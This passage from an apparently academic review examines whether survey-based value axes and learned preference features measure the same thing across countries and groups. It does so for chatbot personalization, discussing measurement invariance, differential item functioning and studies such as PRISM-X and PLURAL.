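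Meuleman and colleagues dispute this part of the argument too. One response is to fit the curve instead of a straight line, as item response theory has long done. Sokolov used a method designed for questions with a few ordered answers, and the index still failed the invariance test. The choice questions are also evidence against arithmetic as the main explanation. One of them is about accepting homosexuality, which almost everyone in some countries rejects, yet choice was the part of the index that passed.

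But a better model can't supply missing information. If 98% of 1,500 respondents give the lowest answer, the estimated loading depends on the other 30. Whether the test fails or passes in that country, the result is weak evidence about whether people there understand the question differently. In *Against the Mainstream*, their rejoinder to the critics, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert offer a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. The proof establishes a possible cause of failure, but not how much of the failure in a given survey it explains.

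Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The Mismeasure of Culture*, found a similar pattern in 30 countries, using eight statements about whether society is fair. Answers varied least in countries such as Serbia and Lebanon, where people largely agreed that society was unfair, and the factor model fitted badly there. The model reached scalar invariance only in a group of countries with the most varied opinions, including Denmark and the United States. The alignment method reduced the spread between countries' scores by four fifths and put Turkey, Serbia and Greece slightly above India. The unadjusted scores correlated at 0.60 with the quality of government. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the adjustment removed real differences.

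They may well be right about Serbia and Lebanon, but the correlation can't establish it. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a preprint responding to their article, simulates the same situation and finds that shifts in how readily people endorse items can weaken, inflate or suppress correlations between countries, depending on whether the bias runs in the same direction as the real differences. Indians, for instance, rated their society as very fair despite low scores for government and social mobility. They may believe this, or they may tend to agree with statements, and a correlation across 30 countries doesn't show which.

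Researchers also sometimes disagree about what counts as bias. Kusano and colleagues describe a dispute over Libya, where homosexuality is illegal and nearly all respondents reject it. Fischer's team thinks the law may stop people from giving their real opinion. Welzel's team regards the law as part of the culture that the question is meant to measure. Both positions are reasonable for a national average. Adapting a chatbot to a user requires that person's own opinion, so an answer given out of fear would be an error even if it accurately reflects the country's culture.

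### Milder objections to strict testing

Other researchers accept the factor model but consider the usual invariance requirements too strict. Psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argue that groups can be compared even when some items are relatively easier for one group to endorse. If two of ten statements are easier to agree with in one country and two others are harder by the same amount, scalar invariance fails, but the total scores may still allow a fair comparison. According to Bratt, they also maintain that a statistical test can't replace the work of showing that a measure is equivalent. Funder and Gardiner (2024) call the tone of the debate "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They worry that strict requirements penalize researchers who collect data in several countries but not those who study only students on their own campus.

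Bratt tested how much simple averages distort results, using answers about trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries over 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. He compared countries' simple averages with scores from the alignment method. Across countries, the two correlated at 0.994 to 0.999 for trust in other people and at 0.983 to 0.998 for trust in political institutions, so the adjustment made almost no difference there. The two methods agreed less consistently on changes within a single country. For political trust over time, they correlated at 0.904 in the United Kingdom and 0.786 in Belgium.

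This result supports the use of simple averages, but the trust questions were an unusually favorable case. The factor model fitted them well in the individual countries, whereas the emancipative index failed the configural test. The two kinds of score could also agree while sharing a bias.

Bratt found such a bias. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people completed themselves. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned, while the other countries showed no such fall. The invariance test didn't detect the problem. In 23 countries that took part throughout, it flagged 6.9% of the parameters for social trust in the pandemic round, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. This is probably because the change shifted all the answers together, as acquiescence can. Passing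 the test therefore doesn't guarantee comparability, although some of its advocates have said that it does.

Those advocates have also begun to consider more than the test when judging comparisons. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, propose a broader framework that draws on causal inference and on research into survey error and cross-cultural bias.

### One user instead of a country

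Most of the defence doesn't apply to an individual profile. One user's answers contain random error that can't be averaged out across a national sample. Collecting more answers from the same person reduces that error but doesn't remove any shift in answers shared by people from their country. A strong correlation between countries' scores and their levels of democracy also doesn't show that two users with the same score want the same thing.

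Several sceptics themselves distinguish individual scores from country averages. Kusano and colleagues argue that researchers developed invariance tests to make the selection of individuals fair, and that the tests remain valuable for that purpose. Bratt advises against using simple averages in analyses of individual data. Robitzsch and Lüdtke's point about differences that cancel out, however, also applies to individuals, because the differences cancel in one person's total as well as in a country's average.

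For individuals, even scalar invariance isn't enough. It ensures that people with the same attribute have the same expected score, but a personalizer starts with the score and has to infer the attribute. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, derives the best estimate for a person with total score *S* when the factor model holds:

estimated *ξ* = (1 − *ω*)*κ* + *ω*(*S* − Σ*τ*) / Σ*λ*

Here *κ* is the average of the person's group, and *ω* (omega) is the share of the variation in total scores that the factor explains. The estimate falls between the person's answers and their group's average, and is closer to the group's average when the questionnaire is less reliable.

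Suppose two users give identical answers that, taken at face value, put both at *ξ* = 1. One user's group has an average of 0 and the other's has an average of 0.5. If *ω* is 0.9 in both groups, the estimates of the users' *ξ* are 0.90 and 0.95, a negligible difference. If *ω* is 0.44, about the reliability of the three-item trait scales in Laajaj and colleagues' face-to-face surveys, the estimates are 0.44 and 0.72. The same score can therefore indicate different levels of the attribute even when the items work identically in both groups.

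The problem can be small when the questionnaire is good and the groups are similar. Sočan applied the formula to a ten-item resilience questionnaire that had passed the scalar test between Slovenians with more and less education. The two groups differed in average resilience and in *ω*, but the estimates for people from the two groups with the same score differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or below, out of 40.

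Using the formula would give two people different profiles for the same answers because of where they come from. This may be more accurate on average, but users could reasonably object. A developer can mostly avoid the choice by collecting more evidence about each person, since the group's average matters less as *ω* approaches 1.

A personalizer judged only by user satisfaction may not need comparable scores. It could learn from users' reactions that people who score 3.0 in one country like the same replies as people who score 3.5 in another. The score would then only have to help predict satisfaction, whatever it measured. This is the defenders' argument about external links, applied to individuals rather than countries, and it is quite strong here.

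It does require enough feedback from each group and a system that learns the differences between them. Suppose 90% of users come from group A, and a single rule for everyone predicts the preferred reply 80% of the time in A but only 50% of the time in B. Overall accuracy is 77%, which looks respectable even though the rule does no better than chance in group B. Comparability matters again when a developer applies the rule to a country with no feedback yet, or tells users that they are "more traditional than most people".

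### Evidence that would help

Supporters of using the axes for personalization would need to show that the axes predict individual choices within countries. For example, they could recruit people in Sweden, Ghana and Vietnam who have the same emancipative values score and check whether they prefer the same replies. If the relationship between score and choice had the same slope and intercept in every country, a failed factor model would matter little. If only national averages predicted choices, a system could use the user's country instead of the questionnaire. To support the arithmetic explanation, they could add questions on the same subjects that fewer people answer at the extremes and see whether the loadings become more similar across countries.

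Critics would need to show that non-invariance changes what happens to users. They could count how many people get a different label once a model allows for biased items, and test whether those people prefer the replies chosen with the corrected label. They would also need to show that the bias persists. When Bratt tested the same 12 countries in every survey round, a few items kept failing, such as one on fairness in France. But many other flagged parameters changed from round to round, so a developer who corrected for all of them would partly be correcting for chance.

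## Choosing between chatbot answers in five countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked 15,000 people to choose between chatbot answers. They used these choices to place people on the two World Values Survey axes, traditional versus secular-rational and survival versus self-expression. The survey comes close to providing the evidence needed to settle the dispute over those axes. Most earlier work on whose values chatbots reflect relied on general social surveys, which don't ask people what they want from a chatbot.

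The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching national populations on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 prompts drawn at random from 60. The prompts covered everyday uses, such as explaining quantum mechanics, planning a budget or preparing for a talk with one's mother. Each prompt came with four short answers. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Of the other three, two represented opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced. Llama also wrote these, and Zhang and colleagues selected and labelled them by hand. Professional translators put everything into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, except for a few prompts that made no sense abroad, such as one about the SAT. In India, half the participants chose to read Hindi and half English.

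The two axes account for 42 of the prompts (70%). On one axis, a secular-rational answer scores 1, a balanced answer 0.5 and a traditional answer 0. A person's position is the average score of the answers they chose. Someone who picks two traditional answers, one balanced and one secular-rational gets (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.375. The other axis works the same way, with 1 for self-expression and 0 for survival. The main analysis leaves out every prompt on which the person chose the default answer.

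In all five countries, scores clustered around the balanced point but spread widely in every direction. The countries looked much alike, which is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel derived these axes from differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday prompts are too unpolitical to reveal those differences.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer people had seen. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers took the lowest model score on each axis and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional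 and survival values.

The human and model scores aren't quite comparable. A person gets a 1 for choosing an answer that Zhang and colleagues picked to represent one end of the axis. A model gets a 1 for any answer that GPT-4o finds more secular-rational than the balanced one, even slightly. A model with mildly secular answers could therefore score close to 1, so the models may be less extreme than their scores make them look.

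### How much of the variation is real?

People often chose the default answer, much more so in some countries than in others. The table estimates how many choices this leaves for each person's score, assuming each axis has 21 prompts, so a person sees about seven. The last column gives the standard deviation that scores would have if everyone picked at random among the three labelled answers.

| Country | Default answer chosen | Scored choices per axis | Spread from random choice |
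|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 | 0.22 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 | 0.21 |
| India | 35% | 4.6 | 0.19 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a spread of 0.25 is large. If people made three random choices per axis, 55% would score off-centre on both axes, about 14% in each quadrant, and about 40% would score 0.5 or more on both. So if the lowest model scores were near 0.5, people with no consistent values would produce a figure close to the reported 41%.

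This doesn't mean people chose at random, but the spread alone can't show that they have stable positions. Zhang and colleagues report no reliability estimate. They could get one by scoring each person separately on two halves of their prompts and correlating the scores. Random choice would also pull every country's average towards 0.5, which is another possible reason the countries look alike.

Leaving out the default answers is defensible because most of them lean towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including them would give people two chances to pick that end of an axis. When Zhang and colleagues did include them, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values. But the main analysis discards most of the Americans' choices, the ones in which they preferred what a model would normally say. This matters when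 interpreting an estimate that models match only 41% of people's preferences.

### Is a traditional answer traditional to everyone?

The scoring assumes that readers see the same values in an answer as the people who labelled it. For example, one prompt is a request for help talking to one's mother, and the traditional answer recommends respect, deference and obedience. An American may choose that answer because they believe in parental authority, while a Hindi speaker with the same beliefs may see it as merely polite.

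Suppose an average person reading English picks each of the three answers a third of the time, for an expected score of 0.5. If the Hindi wording makes the traditional answer twice as attractive, a Hindi reader with the same values picks it half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, and the expected score falls to 0.375. This would be differential item functioning (DIF), because the two readers differ only in the language of the prompt.

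Averaging also assumes that every prompt separates traditional from secular people equally well, which seems unlikely. For a prompt about how mitochondria came to be in human cells, the traditional answer credits a divine hand. For one about explaining computers to a beginner, the traditional answer compares a computer to a loom. Both choices count as 0, although the first may well reflect a person's religion and the second probably has little to do with their values. For a prompt about the chatbot's own capabilities, two answers are labelled secular-rational and none traditional, so nobody can score below 0.5.

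People may also choose an answer because it is more useful. For a question about how to change a flat tyre, the default answer lists the steps. The survival answer is introduced as a step-by-step guide but contains no steps, and the self-expression answer suggests a deeper connection with the car. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged answers on something other than values, and that they might have chosen differently if they had used their own prompts.

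The appendices contain no test of invariance or DIF in people's choices. The closest check compares the GPT-4o judge's labels with the hand-made ones. On the traditional axis, they agreed 80% of the time in both English and Hindi. On the survival axis, they agreed 89% of the time in English and 88% in Hindi. This suggests that the translations preserved whatever GPT-4o responds to, but it doesn't show how Hindi speakers read them. The judge could also have its own biases. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes tests of whether a language model rates more severely under some conditions or for some groups, and researchers could apply these tests to GPT-4o's judgments in each language.

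An exploratory study with about 200 people per country gives the axes some support. Participants could write the answers they would have liked, and the two axes were especially important in distinguishing their preferences. But the samples were small and unrepresentative, and an axis can matter in two countries even if the same answer reflects a different position on it in each.

### A negative result

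Zhang and colleagues say they use the two axes to establish a "strong negative result", that the usual way of collecting preferences fails even on dimensions this broad. Developers typically sample several answers from a model independently and ask people to pick one. If all the answers lean the same way, nobody can express a preference for the alternative, and a model trained on the choices can't learn it. The researchers don't claim that the two axes capture all human values.

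The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one answer of a given kind makes another of the same kind less likely. The model generates four answers from a single prompt that tells it to represent diverse values. Averaged across models, the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

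To see whether this helps with training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the most traditional answer in each set, then trained a small Llama model on those choices with direct preference optimization. When the sets came from independent samples of one model, the trained model's replies beat the original model's in 49% of comparisons, no better than chance. They won 56% when the sets were PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and 81% when the sets were negatively correlated answers from one model.

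The defence works well for these experiments. GPT-4o both chose the answers and judged the trained models, so the experiments tested only whether a model could learn GPT-4o's standard for "traditional". Models mostly couldn't learn it from ordinary samples, and that result holds whether or not people in India share the standard. The finding that people often pick answers that models rarely give also doesn't depend on each person having a stable position.

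The defence doesn't cover the 41%, the similarity between countries or any use of the scores as individual profiles. All of these depend on the scores measuring people's values, and comparisons between countries also depend on the scores measuring them equally well in each country. Zhang and colleagues don't propose using the scores to personalize chatbots, but a developer who wanted to do that would need a further test.

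### A test for three-way choices

The survey has a convenient structure for such a test, because each prompt can serve as an item with three categories. Let *ξ* be how far a person leans towards secular-rational values. The probability of choosing answer *k* is then

P(*k* | *ξ*) = exp(*aₖξ* + *cₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*aⱼξ* + *cⱼ*)

where the sum runs over the three answers. Here *cₖ* is the answer's general appeal, and *aₖ* is how much that appeal grows as *ξ* rises. Only differences between answers matter, so both can be set to zero for the balanced answer.

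An analyst would first fit this model separately in each country. The secular-rational answer should have a positive *a* and the traditional answer a negative one. If the *a* for a traditional answer is near zero in India, choosing it there reveals nothing about a person's values, and the prompt doesn't belong on the axis. The model doesn't assume that the balanced answer lies in the middle, so fitting it also tests whether the balanced answer belongs there.

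Next, the metric test requires each prompt to have the same *a* in every country, and the scalar test then requires the same *c* as well. Prompts that pass both tests can anchor the scale, and any prompt whose *a* or *c* still differs between countries has DIF. The analyst could then recalculate everyone's position, allowing for those differences, and count how many people move to the other side of the axis.

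Each person's 20 prompts were random, so the ones they didn't see don't depend on who they are, and the model can use the choices that exist. Prompts missing from a whole country can't be compared there or serve as anchors for it. Default choices, however, may be more common among people with certain values, so it would be safer to keep the default as a fourth category with its own *a* and *c*.

Keeping the default choices would also save a lot of data. The values of *a* depend on how choices on different prompts correlate, and only about 322 people in each country saw any given pair of prompts. Dropping the default choices would leave about 49 Americans for a typical pair, compared with 136 Indians.

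Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran a similar analysis with about 100 language models as the respondents. They fitted item-response models to translated test questions in each language and used the questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors. On a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination (how well a question separates stronger from weaker respondents), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. This is only a hint about human preferences, because the respondents were language models and the problems had right answers. If people's choices behave similarly, the assumption that every prompt separates people equally well will fail first.

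Like other invariance tests, this one would miss a shift that affects all the prompts, for example if Hindi makes every traditional answer sound more natural. Comparing Indians who read Hindi with those who read English doesn't solve this, because they chose the language themselves and probably differ in schooling and in other ways. Assigning bilingual people to a language at random would separate the effect of the wording from differences between readers.

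Outsiders can't easily run the test. Zhang and colleagues print the 60 prompts with their answers and labels, but the data they link to come from a later project, Community Alignment, and don't include the survey's individual choices. That public dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, who chose between answers produced by negatively correlated sampling. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers could at least check whether individuals choose consistently. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and these explanations could show which answers people in one country read differently from people in the others.

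The dataset is less suited to a differential item functioning (DIF) test. Its answers represent "diverse values" in general rather than the ends of a named axis, so researchers would have to label them first. Although 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators, ten is far too few to estimate how one prompt works in one country. All the annotators needed some English, and about 82% of those in India had completed at least post-secondary education. Zhang and colleagues built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but could not balance education, so the dataset provides little evidence about people with little schooling.

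### PLURAL: from survey answers to chatbot preferences

Another public dataset, from *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), avoids the cost of recruiting annotators by using existing answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. The researchers sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model wrote scenarios in which someone asks a chatbot for advice, with one reply that fits the respondent's answers and one that doesn't. The dataset has about 500,000 examples, all in English.

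PLURAL covers far more countries than Community Alignment and doesn't reduce people to two axes. But no respondent saw the replies they are listed as preferring. A woman who told an interviewer that children should learn obedience may still want a chatbot to help her reason with her son. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that survey answers predict which replies people prefer, since choices between everyday chatbot answers hardly differed between countries whose survey answers differ.

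Agarwal and colleagues show that the generated examples retain the survey's differences between countries. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the examples, compared with 20% by chance. However, any bias in the survey, such as a mistranslated question that made Japanese answers unusual, would also help the classifier.

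They also trained a Llama model on each country's examples and asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan whether its reply or another model's was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The table gives the estimated probability that they chose the PLURAL model's reply.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 | Not tested |

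The results for India and Japan are clearly above chance, but the two results for Brazil are not. The results may overstate the difference users would notice, because Agarwal and colleagues used the 36 prompts on which an automated judge had found the largest gaps between the models. The participants in India and Brazil were mostly young men, and what they consider typical of their country may partly be a stereotype.

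The larger problem for personalization is that the study analysed which reply participants thought fit their country, and a reply can be typical of Japan without suiting a particular Japanese user. One participant wrote that Japanese society values harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Agarwal and colleagues also asked which reply was closer to each participant's own values, but they left those answers out of the analysis because the sample was too small to estimate a population's values from personal views. A better test for personalization would give people the survey questions first and then let them choose between replies generated from their own answers. If the survey answers predicted those choices equally well in India, Brazil and Japan, PLURAL's method would have much stronger support.

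## Axes drawn from users' own instructions and ratings

A developer could ask users what they want from a chatbot, or work out from their ratings which differences between users matter, instead of borrowing axes from psychology. These axes would at least concern chatbots and wouldn't depend on a theory from another field. Locally developed inventories, such as the South African one, also started from people's own descriptions. But users may still mean different things by the words they supply for an axis.

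### Six axes from written instructions

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed up with participants in PRISM, one of the benchmarks for AlignXpert. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies and wrote a few sentences on how a chatbot should behave. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned for a second study.

GPT-5.4 read each person's instructions and listed dimensions with two contrasting ends, such as warm and human-like versus cold and robotic. Kirk and colleagues grouped dimensions with similar meanings into six clusters. GPT-5.4 then named the clusters, defined their ends and placed each participant on the resulting axes.

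| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Short and direct | Elaborate and conversational |
| Factual honesty | Accurate and reliable | Speculative or fabricated |
| Respectfulness | Polite | Blunt or rude |
| Neutrality | Balanced | Takes sides |
| Content restriction | Strict safety rules | Uncensored |
| Warmth | Friendly and human-like | Distant and machine-like |

These axes have an advantage over the Big Five because a chatbot can give short answers to someone who asks for them without a theory about which replies suit conscientious people. Participants also seemed more comfortable with this approach. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of personalization at an average of about 76 when it used stated preferences, 73 when it used ratings of replies, and 50 when it used psychological characteristics such as mood or personality.

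However, the researchers chose the number of clusters, and that choice affects what an axis means. When they sorted single topic words from the same instructions into 20 clusters, "honesty and not lying" was separate from "factual truthfulness", but the six-axis version combines the two. That combined axis probably doesn't separate users well, since few people would ask for fabricated information.

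A more basic problem is that people can use the same word to ask for different things. Suppose two users write "be respectful". One expects a chatbot to point out a mistake plainly, and the other expects it to hint. GPT-5.4 would place both at the polite end, and a chatbot that treated them alike would disappoint one of them. To detect this, researchers would need to show both users the same replies and ask which are respectful.

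PRISM-X has too few people from most places to compare groups on this. About 42% of the returning participants were born in Britain or the United States, 60% had a university degree, and 97% rated their English as advanced or better. Only 14 were born in Asia, and 47 of the 49 born in Africa came from South Africa. Five people had not finished secondary school.

The instructions seem stable over time. Daily use of language models rose from 5.3% of participants to 32.3% in two years, yet 92% agreed that their old instructions still reflected their preferences. About 47% edited the text when invited to, mostly in small ways. Of the 20 topic clusters, only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. Seeing their old answers probably encouraged people to agree with them, so the 92% figure may be somewhat too high. Stability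 also doesn't show that users mean the same thing by their instructions, because each user may have kept their own idea of respect for two years.

### Hidden features learned from ratings

Other methods don't need words at all. They look for patterns in users' choices and represent each user's judgment of a reply as

*R* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Here *f*ᵢ is the reply's score on a hidden feature, which a neural network computes, and *w*ᵢ is how much the user cares about that feature. Guan and colleagues' formula for explicit axes has the same form, but here the method learns both the features and the weights. The probability that a user prefers reply A to reply B is

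P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)))

*LoRe* (2025) assumes that a small number of features can describe the preferences of many users. Training adjusts the features and each user's weights on them to make the users' actual choices as probable as possible. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, which takes a few examples.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes variational preference learning, which Li and colleagues compared with AlignX, as using two networks. One compresses a user's past choices into a hidden variable, and the other uses that variable to score new replies. The second network is the same for everyone, so two users with the same hidden variable get the same predictions.

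Kirk and colleagues tested a related design on real people. Their personalized model adds ten learned vectors to each prompt and builds them as a weighted mixture of components shared by all users. Participants saw one reply from each of four models, without knowing which model was which. They chose the reply from the personalized model 31.8% of the time, from a Llama model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings 28.5%, from the original Llama model 22.0%, and from a model with a description of the user in its prompt 17.7%.

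Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings. After whole conversations, participants rated the personalized model only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, or that the pooled model had already learned what people tend to want on particular topics. Both trained models also wrote longer and more flattering replies, and participants tended to reward both qualities.

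### Why shared features need a shared meaning

The features *f* have no label for the user's group. In terms of the measurement model, the difference between two replies on a feature acts as a loading, which the formula makes equal for everyone. The formula also has no intercept to allow for one group preferring a particular reply for reasons other than these features. These methods therefore assume metric and scalar invariance.

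Suppose a method has one feature, which roughly captures politeness. Users in groups A and B care equally about politeness and pick the reply they find more polite 88% of the time. Both groups think a reply with a greeting is more polite than one without. But group A finds it polite when a chatbot hints at a mistake, while group B finds hints condescending and prefers a plain correction.

If most of the data come from A, the feature will score both greetings and hints as polite. A user in B then picks the higher-scoring reply 88% of the time when the choice is about greetings and 12% of the time when it is about corrections. If the user makes equally many choices of each kind, their best-fitting weight is zero. The model then predicts even odds for every choice and represents the user as indifferent to politeness, although the user's choices are as consistent as those of anyone in A.

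The method could solve the problem by learning a second feature, which is an advantage over a fixed list of axes. But it would learn that feature only if the feature improved its predictions enough. If B makes up 10% of users, raising accuracy for B from 50% to 88% adds 3.8 percentage points to overall accuracy. A feature that raises accuracy for A, the other 90%, by only 5 points adds 4.5. With room for one more feature, a method that maximizes overall accuracy would learn the one for A.

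The formula also doesn't determine what the learned features represent. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as possible meanings. But a model with features *f*₁ and *f*₂ makes the same predictions as one with features *f*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ − *f*₂, if the weights change from *w*₁ and *w*₂ to (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2 and (*w*₁ − *w*₂)/2. If the original features were brevity and warmth, the first new feature would combine the two.

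Some methods limit such changes by restricting the weights. According to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), *LoRe* requires weights that are positive and add up to one. Even then, the features can come out in a different order each time a developer trains the model, so the third feature in a model trained on Brazilian users may not match the third in one trained on Indian users. Researchers would have to match the features before comparing them, much as they use Procrustes rotation to align personality factors.

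A more practical test would compare the features without naming them. A developer could learn features from one group, keep them fixed, and fit only the weights for users in another group. If features learned from the second group's choices predicted that group's new choices much better, the first set would have missed something. Both sets should be learned from equal amounts of data, or the comparison would mostly measure sample size.

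### Users who disagree with the majority

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooled training suits the majority. If 60% of raters prefer direct replies and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on all the ratings will favor directness. Gârbacea also points out that current preference data mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people, and expects personalization to help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. Methods with shared features may not achieve this, because the majority's choices also influence those features most.

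Dong and colleagues tested how well such users fare by comparing eight methods on three datasets. They defined a minority user as someone who agrees with the majority's choice less than half the time. The clearest example, one of eight users in the Personal-LLM dataset, agreed with the majority only 33% of the time.

An ordinary model trained on everyone's choices failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate model trained only on the user's own choices succeeded. A personalized model that also learned from other users had the best average accuracy on all three datasets, beating the separate models by up to 6%, but it only partly captured the minority user's preferences. Dong and colleagues rate variational preference learning as able to adapt to new users but not to protect minority users. The method with the best average accuracy may therefore be the wrong choice for the users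 personalization was supposed to help.

The evidence is limited, though, because the eight users in Personal-LLM are reward models, programs that score replies with complete consistency, whereas real people sometimes contradict themselves. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to both rank and rate the same four conversations, the two measures agreed on the best model only 68.8% of the time. Simulating individuals is also difficult. When given a participant's profile and conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favorite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

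Separate models also need a lot of data. PRISM has about 46 ratings per person, far fewer than Dong and colleagues used to train separate models. In their tests with new users, a method called group preference optimization came close to the accuracy of separate models after only 30 to 300 choices. This result is promising, but these users were also synthetic.

None of these tests shows why a minority user disagrees. The user may want something different, or may want the same thing but interpret the replies differently. A separate model can predict the user's choices in either case. A shared feature can predict them only in the first case, unless the method learns another feature for the user's different interpretation.

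### Five qualities in Germany and the United States

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2026), compared real groups on axes they defined in advance. In the two countries, 1,095 people each read chatbot replies to five prompts about gender. They rated every reply for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. DeepL translated the material into German, and a native speaker checked it.

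Participants first read definitions of the five qualities, and Ali and colleagues say this ensured consistent interpretation across cultural contexts. But the definitions also need interpreting. Toxicity, for example, includes rudeness and disrespect, which people may judge differently. The paper reports no test of invariance or differential item functioning.

Ratings differed by gender and race. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Ali and colleagues describe this as rating the replies "18% less toxic". If half of women called a reply toxic, these odds would imply that about 45% of men did. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 58% higher odds for sensitivity.

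A general tendency to agree is unlikely to explain the results for Black participants, because it should have raised all five ratings, and their ratings for toxicity and stereotypical bias were almost the same as those of White participants. But Black participants may still have had a different idea of what emotional awareness involves, or a lower threshold for saying that a reply had it. Participants as a whole didn't treat emotional awareness as simply good, since they also rated 20.8% of the replies they considered emotionally aware as toxic. An angry reply to an angry user might well seem both emotionally aware and toxic.

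In the paper's extended version, Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. This result may hide a difference in opinion that was cancelled out by a difference in how the two groups use the scale.

The data can't easily separate the two, because each reply received only about three ratings per quality across both countries combined, far too few to test how a reply functions in each country. A better design would have everyone rate a small common set of replies alongside the random ones, so that the common replies could serve as items in an invariance test.

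The same uncertainty affects the models that Ali and colleagues trained on each group's ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings, but GPT-4o-mini scored both by the same standard. Its ratings agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time in a check that also covered toxicity, but this doesn't show that Black participants would agree with its ratings. A model could therefore score lower because it had learned what Black participants value.

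### Testing two language versions of a survey

In *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026) tested whether their survey questions worked the same way for two groups. They studied whether users of a dating platform would let an AI agent write to their matches and would talk to someone else's agent. The survey had 2,385 responses in Russian and 232 in English, all from the same platform over the same five weeks.

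Seven questions covered two attitudes. Four were about sending one's own agent, and three were about receiving messages or otherwise dealing with other people's agents. A model with two factors fitted better than a model with one, although the factors correlated at 0.92. For each question, the probability of choosing answer *k* or a more favorable one was

P(answer ≥ *k* | *ξ*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*ξ* − *bₖ*)))

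This extends the curve for yes-or-no items to items with several ordered answers. Here *ξ* is a person's receptivity to agents, with a standard deviation of 1, and each step up the scale has its own threshold *bₖ*.

The team first fitted the model with the same *a* and *b* values in both languages. They then let one question at a time have separate values in English and checked whether the fit improved by more than chance would explain. Because they ran seven tests, they used a stricter criterion for each. Two of the seven questions failed, both about dealing with other people's agents.

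| Question | Lowest threshold in Russian | Lowest threshold in English |
|---|---|---|
| How would you feel if someone's AI agent replied to you? | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Your agent and another agent look for common interests before you join | −1.73 | −0.94 |

At the same level of receptivity, people who answered in English were more likely to choose the most negative option. For the second question, that option was "strange and frightening". With the joint model's *a* value (3.28), someone one standard deviation below average in receptivity would choose it about 8% of the time in Russian and 55% in English.

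The researchers then refitted the model with separate values for these two questions and common values for the other five. The English group's average receptivity to other people's agents rose to +0.20. The difference between the languages had been only +0.07 in the original model, with a confidence interval that included zero. The English speakers seemed to be more receptive but also quicker to reject these two scenarios outright. These effects had nearly cancelled out, so a comparison of total scores would not have shown either one.

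Next, they checked whether their main finding depended on the faulty questions. People were much more willing to send an agent than to talk to one, and the correction only reduced the gap between the two thresholds from 0.71 to 0.69 standard deviations. They also tested the questions for gender bias before interpreting women's lower receptivity. Only the question about two agents talking showed bias, and women still scored lower after the correction.

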